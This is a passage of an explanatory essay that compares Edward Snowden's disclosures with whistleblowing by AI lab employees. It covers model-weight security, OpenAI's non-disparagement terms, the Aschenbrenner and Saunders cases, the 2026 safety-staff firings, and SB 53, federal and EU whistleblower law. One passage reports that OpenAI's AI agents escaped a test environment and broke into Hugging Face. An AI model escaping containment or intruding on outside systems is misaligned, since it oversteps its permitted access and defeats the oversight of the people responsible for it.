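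Labs have adopted some such measures. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic says that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. It has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own employees, and this monitoring could also expose someone talking to the press.

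These accounts come partly from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, and they leave out the numbers needed for a comparison with RAND's proposals, such as how many people at each lab can copy the weights. That number is hard to infer from the use of turnstiles and former FBI agents.

The burden of protecting weights is probably bearable, at least up to SL3, because most employees only need to use the model and never have to read the weights themselves. The restrictions would mainly affect a minority of researchers. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) would not meet the SL3 rules because it gives users full access to the weights. The people most inconvenienced would therefore include some who are trying to make models safer.

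Protecting insights hinders research more, because researchers make progress by sharing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at their third security level, where a lab would ban removable media and personal devices from AI research and use software to look for unusual behaviour by staff. At the fourth, it would restrict foreign travel and review what employees post on social media. At the fifth, researchers could not work on the most sensitive ideas from home, and the lab might have to provide living quarters on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense. Those with intelligence backgrounds tended to see the strictest physical measures as essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted them.

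## Whistleblowing: whether Snowden's case fits employees of AI labs

A reporting channel works only if employees with concerns trust it. Snowden says he raised his concerns inside the NSA without result, while the agency says he made little effort to do so. That dispute is relevant to AI labs, as are other questions about his case, such as how much material he took.

Most accounts of justified disclosure include four conditions. The person should have evidence of serious wrongdoing or danger and no adequate way of dealing with it inside the organisation. They should also take no more information than they need, and give it to someone fit to act on it and keep it safe. The European Court of Human Rights has used a similar list since *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a case about a Moldovan official who had given a newspaper two letters.

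### Snowden's disclosures

Snowden has a strong case that the phone programme was wrongdoing, because two appeals courts found it unlawful. His case is weaker for much of the rest of what he disclosed. In June 2013, for example, he told a Hong Kong newspaper that the NSA was hacking computers in Hong Kong and mainland China. Spying abroad is the agency's job, and US law allows it. Snowden answered that the targets included a university and businesses, an argument that will persuade people who think foreigners' privacy matters as much as Americans'.

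Whether he had an adequate internal route is harder to settle. Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had taken his worries to more than ten officials and that none of them acted. The NSA replied that it could find only one relevant email, which it released that May. He had sent it in April 2013, four months after he first wrote to Greenwald, to ask the agency's lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute. He did not mention surveillance. Records that VICE News obtained in 2016 showed that he had also spoken to a compliance official, but they contained no complaint about mass surveillance. He may well have complained informally to colleagues, which would leave no record, but there is no good evidence that he made a formal complaint.

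Snowden had reasons not to report through official channels. A presidential directive of October 2012 barred agencies from punishing intelligence employees who used approved channels, but its ban on retaliatory firing did not cover contractors. A law passed a few months later protected contractors elsewhere in government but excluded those working for intelligence agencies. Congress closed this gap only in 2018. As the House committee pointed out, a 1998 law already let contractors take urgent concerns to Congress, but it gave them no remedy if they lost their jobs for doing so. Snowden also knew about Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had complained to an inspector general and to Congress before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act in 2010, but the case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour.

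Even with full protection, Snowden would have been reporting the phone programme to people who had approved it. A secret court had renewed it about every 90 days since 2006, and the congressional intelligence committees knew of it. George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general at the time, said in 2014 that Snowden could have come to him, and that his office might have explained Snowden's "misperceptions" to him. Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, already objected to how the government was reading the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules meant they could only hint at why. An internal report would probably have changed nothing. That defence of leaking is much weaker for the other programmes, since he never tested whether an inspector general or a member of Congress would act on them.

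The reporters Snowden chose were better at judging what to publish than at keeping the documents safe. They consulted officials before publishing and withheld most of the material. But in August 2013 British police stopped Greenwald's partner at Heathrow airport with tens of thousands of the documents, and officials said he was also carrying a password written on paper.

Snowden took more than he needed. A four-page court order was enough to prove that the phone programme existed. His defenders can argue that no single document would have shown the scale of the surveillance, and that he could hardly sort files at his desk. This might justify taking hundreds of documents, but he gave reporters more than 50,000. Reading that many at ten minutes each would take about four years of full-time work.

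### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known AI lab whistleblower, took no documents, as far as anyone has reported. He worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the employer. He refused, although he stood to lose shares worth nearly $2 million, or about 85% of his family's wealth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

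The agreement also barred people who signed it from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders learned of the terms only after someone refused. On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation that included some of the company's paperwork. OpenAI then said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from their promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, though Vox reported that he and other leaders had approved the terms. A few pages of contracts were enough to change the company's policy, and whoever gave them to Vox took about as much as they needed.

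Leopold Aschenbrenner did roughly what Snowden's critics say Snowden should have done. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and wrote a memo warning that the company was protecting its model weights and research secrets poorly. By his account, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*, he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for it. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, a manager told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers, but he says he had removed the confidential parts.

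OpenAI disputes Aschenbrenner's account. It told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". It also rejected his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. No court has examined either version. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI punished an employee for taking a security warning to its own directors, who are among the most suitable people to receive one.

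In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms against people who raised concerns about risk, to set up anonymous reporting to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism.

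The signatories also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, which comes much closer to Snowden's case. They said employees should be free to go directly to the public until an adequate process existed, but accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the request was "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff disclose anything they saw fit. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might object. thezvi supported the rest of the letter but thought this part would do more harm than good. He thought it was reasonable to ask companies not to sue or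 blackball people for sounding the alarm. Beyond that, he thought someone who breaks confidentiality in an emergency should accept the consequences.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI answered that it had an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. A hotline is useful when managers do not know about a problem, but less so when they know and have decided to go ahead. Snowden would have had this difficulty with the phone programme.

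William Saunders, another signatory, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He gave this warning about insider threat without taking anything, but the senators therefore had only his word. William Binney, a former NSA official, had the same difficulty in 2012, when he publicly described domestic surveillance without documents like those that made Snowden's claims much harder to deny.

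### Those who spoke out in 2026

Some lab employees now say publicly what the earlier signatories wanted the right to say. In July 2026 more than 1,300 staff at leading labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there, publicly backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. All three gave opinions about risk without releasing internal documents.

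The firings at OpenAI a few weeks later are a harder case. In July the company had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At the start of October news broke that it had fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in.

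OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and had later asked IT to remove it. Forlini (2026) reported both accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

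Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the researchers had shared and with whom. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that disappearing messages were switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Bloomberg reported that some of the disputed material concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Without knowing what was shared, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers took more than they needed, or whether they were whistleblowers at all.

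The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report about two other OpenAI employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. The two employees were able to raise their concerns internally, and managers listened, but this did not change the decision.

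### Snowden's place in the debate

Few texts about AI whistleblowers mention Snowden by name. He does not appear in the "right to warn" letter or in Saunders's testimony. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide for lab insiders who fear retaliation, covers encrypted messages, lawyers, journalists and bodyguards without mentioning him. People who want legal protection for careful reporting may not want to be compared to him.

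Snowden has attacked OpenAI, but over other matters. In June 2024, after the company appointed former NSA director Paul Nakasone to its board, he called the choice a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" and told people never to trust its products. OpenAI said Nakasone would help it deal with cyber threats. *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision* (Roytburg, 2024) also recalls an April 2023 conference at which Snowden criticised the company for not giving the public its training data, models and weights. He was not urging anyone to steal them, but an employee who shared his view might consider publishing the weights a public service, even though a security team would consider it the worst possible insider breach.

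### Classified information and trade secrets

The largest difference between Snowden and a lab employee is legal. Snowden's documents were classified, so giving them to a reporter exposed him to prison under the Espionage Act. A lab's secrets are mostly *trade secrets*, information valuable because competitors do not have it. Stealing them can also be a federal crime, but prosecutors must show that the person meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. An employee who gives a reporter a safety memo is more likely to face dismissal and a lawsuit than prison.

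US law also protects some disclosures of trade secrets, but it has no equivalent protection for giving classified papers to an official without clearance. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or reports of a danger that breaks no law, and it does not stop an employer from firing the person.

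If the government classified the work of AI labs, employees would be in a position much closer to Snowden's. Giving a memo to the press could become an Espionage Act offence, with no public-interest defence. Outside evaluators such as METR would need security clearances, and state officials without them could no longer receive the evidence. Employees would have to rely on inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees to hear their concerns. Contractors now have protection against reprisals that Snowden lacked, but anyone who lost their clearance would also lose their job, and courts rarely overrule a decision to revoke a clearance.

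### What the whistleblower laws cover

A *protected disclosure* is a report whose subject, recipient and manner of delivery entitle the person who made it to legal protection from retaliation. Three sets of rules matter most for lab employees.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Applies to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
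| People | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former employees | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants |
| Subjects | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Substantial and specific danger to safety, health or national security; security flaws that could allow theft; lawbreaking | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
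| Recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Government officials, people in the company | The company, national authorities, EU bodies |
| Press | No | No | Under conditions |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It would not protect someone with Snowden's job, because it does not cover contractors, and an ordinary system administrator would probably not count as a covered employee either. California's general whistleblower law covers employees of all kinds, but only for reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to keep the person who reported informed about the case.

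The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) noted that it covers security flaws that could let outsiders steal weights or research secrets, the risk Aschenbrenner and Saunders warned about. It would also prevent companies from using contracts to take these rights away. AIWI's account, which runs to January 2026, described the bill as still moving through Congress. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, did not mention it when he summarised the protections available to Californian employees that October.

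Commenting on the OpenAI firings in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock said existing law protected reports to the government or within the company. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups, and said the law probably should not protect them. So even if the three researchers did blow the whistle to METR or Redwood, they probably chose a recipient that the law does not recognise. Excluding METR seems too strict, because OpenAI had itself brought METR in.

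Only the EU protects some disclosures to the press. Its whistleblower directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report in time, or if they have good reason to fear imminent danger to the public or retaliation by the authorities. A researcher in San Francisco may find it hard to use these rules against an American employer. They would not have helped Snowden, because the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

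### Thieves and leak-hunters

An overly broad whistleblower law might let a disgruntled employee hand secrets to a competitor and go unpunished, as Bullock and Arnold accept. They propose limiting who may receive a report, since a spy gains little from a law that protects only confidential reports to officials. Protection can also depend on how the employee obtained the evidence. The American trade-secret immunity does not excuse breaking into files, and the EU directive gives no protection where getting the information was a crime in itself. Hardly any report of danger requires a copy of the model weights, so an employee who took them would have great difficulty explaining why a memo was not enough.

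A lab's search for leakers could also silence people with something important to report. AIWI lists a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to compare news stories with staff emails, Slack messages and internal documents, to look for employees who could have known what the reporters knew. The story appears to have come from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on an unnamed source. It is unclear whether the tool ever identified anyone.

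The alleged bugging of OpenAI's conference room suggests that labs have good reason to look for leaks. But a search like this cannot distinguish a spy from someone reporting a danger, because both had access to the same file. The three fired researchers wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had left other staff afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but checks of personal phones very likely do have that effect.

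A lab could reduce the damage by keeping reports to regulators out of leak investigations and by having someone outside the management chain approve any search of an employee's private messages. How many files Snowden took is still disputed, which suggests that good records of file access can also help a whistleblower. An employee who copied only three memos, for example, could use the lab's logs to show that they copied nothing else.
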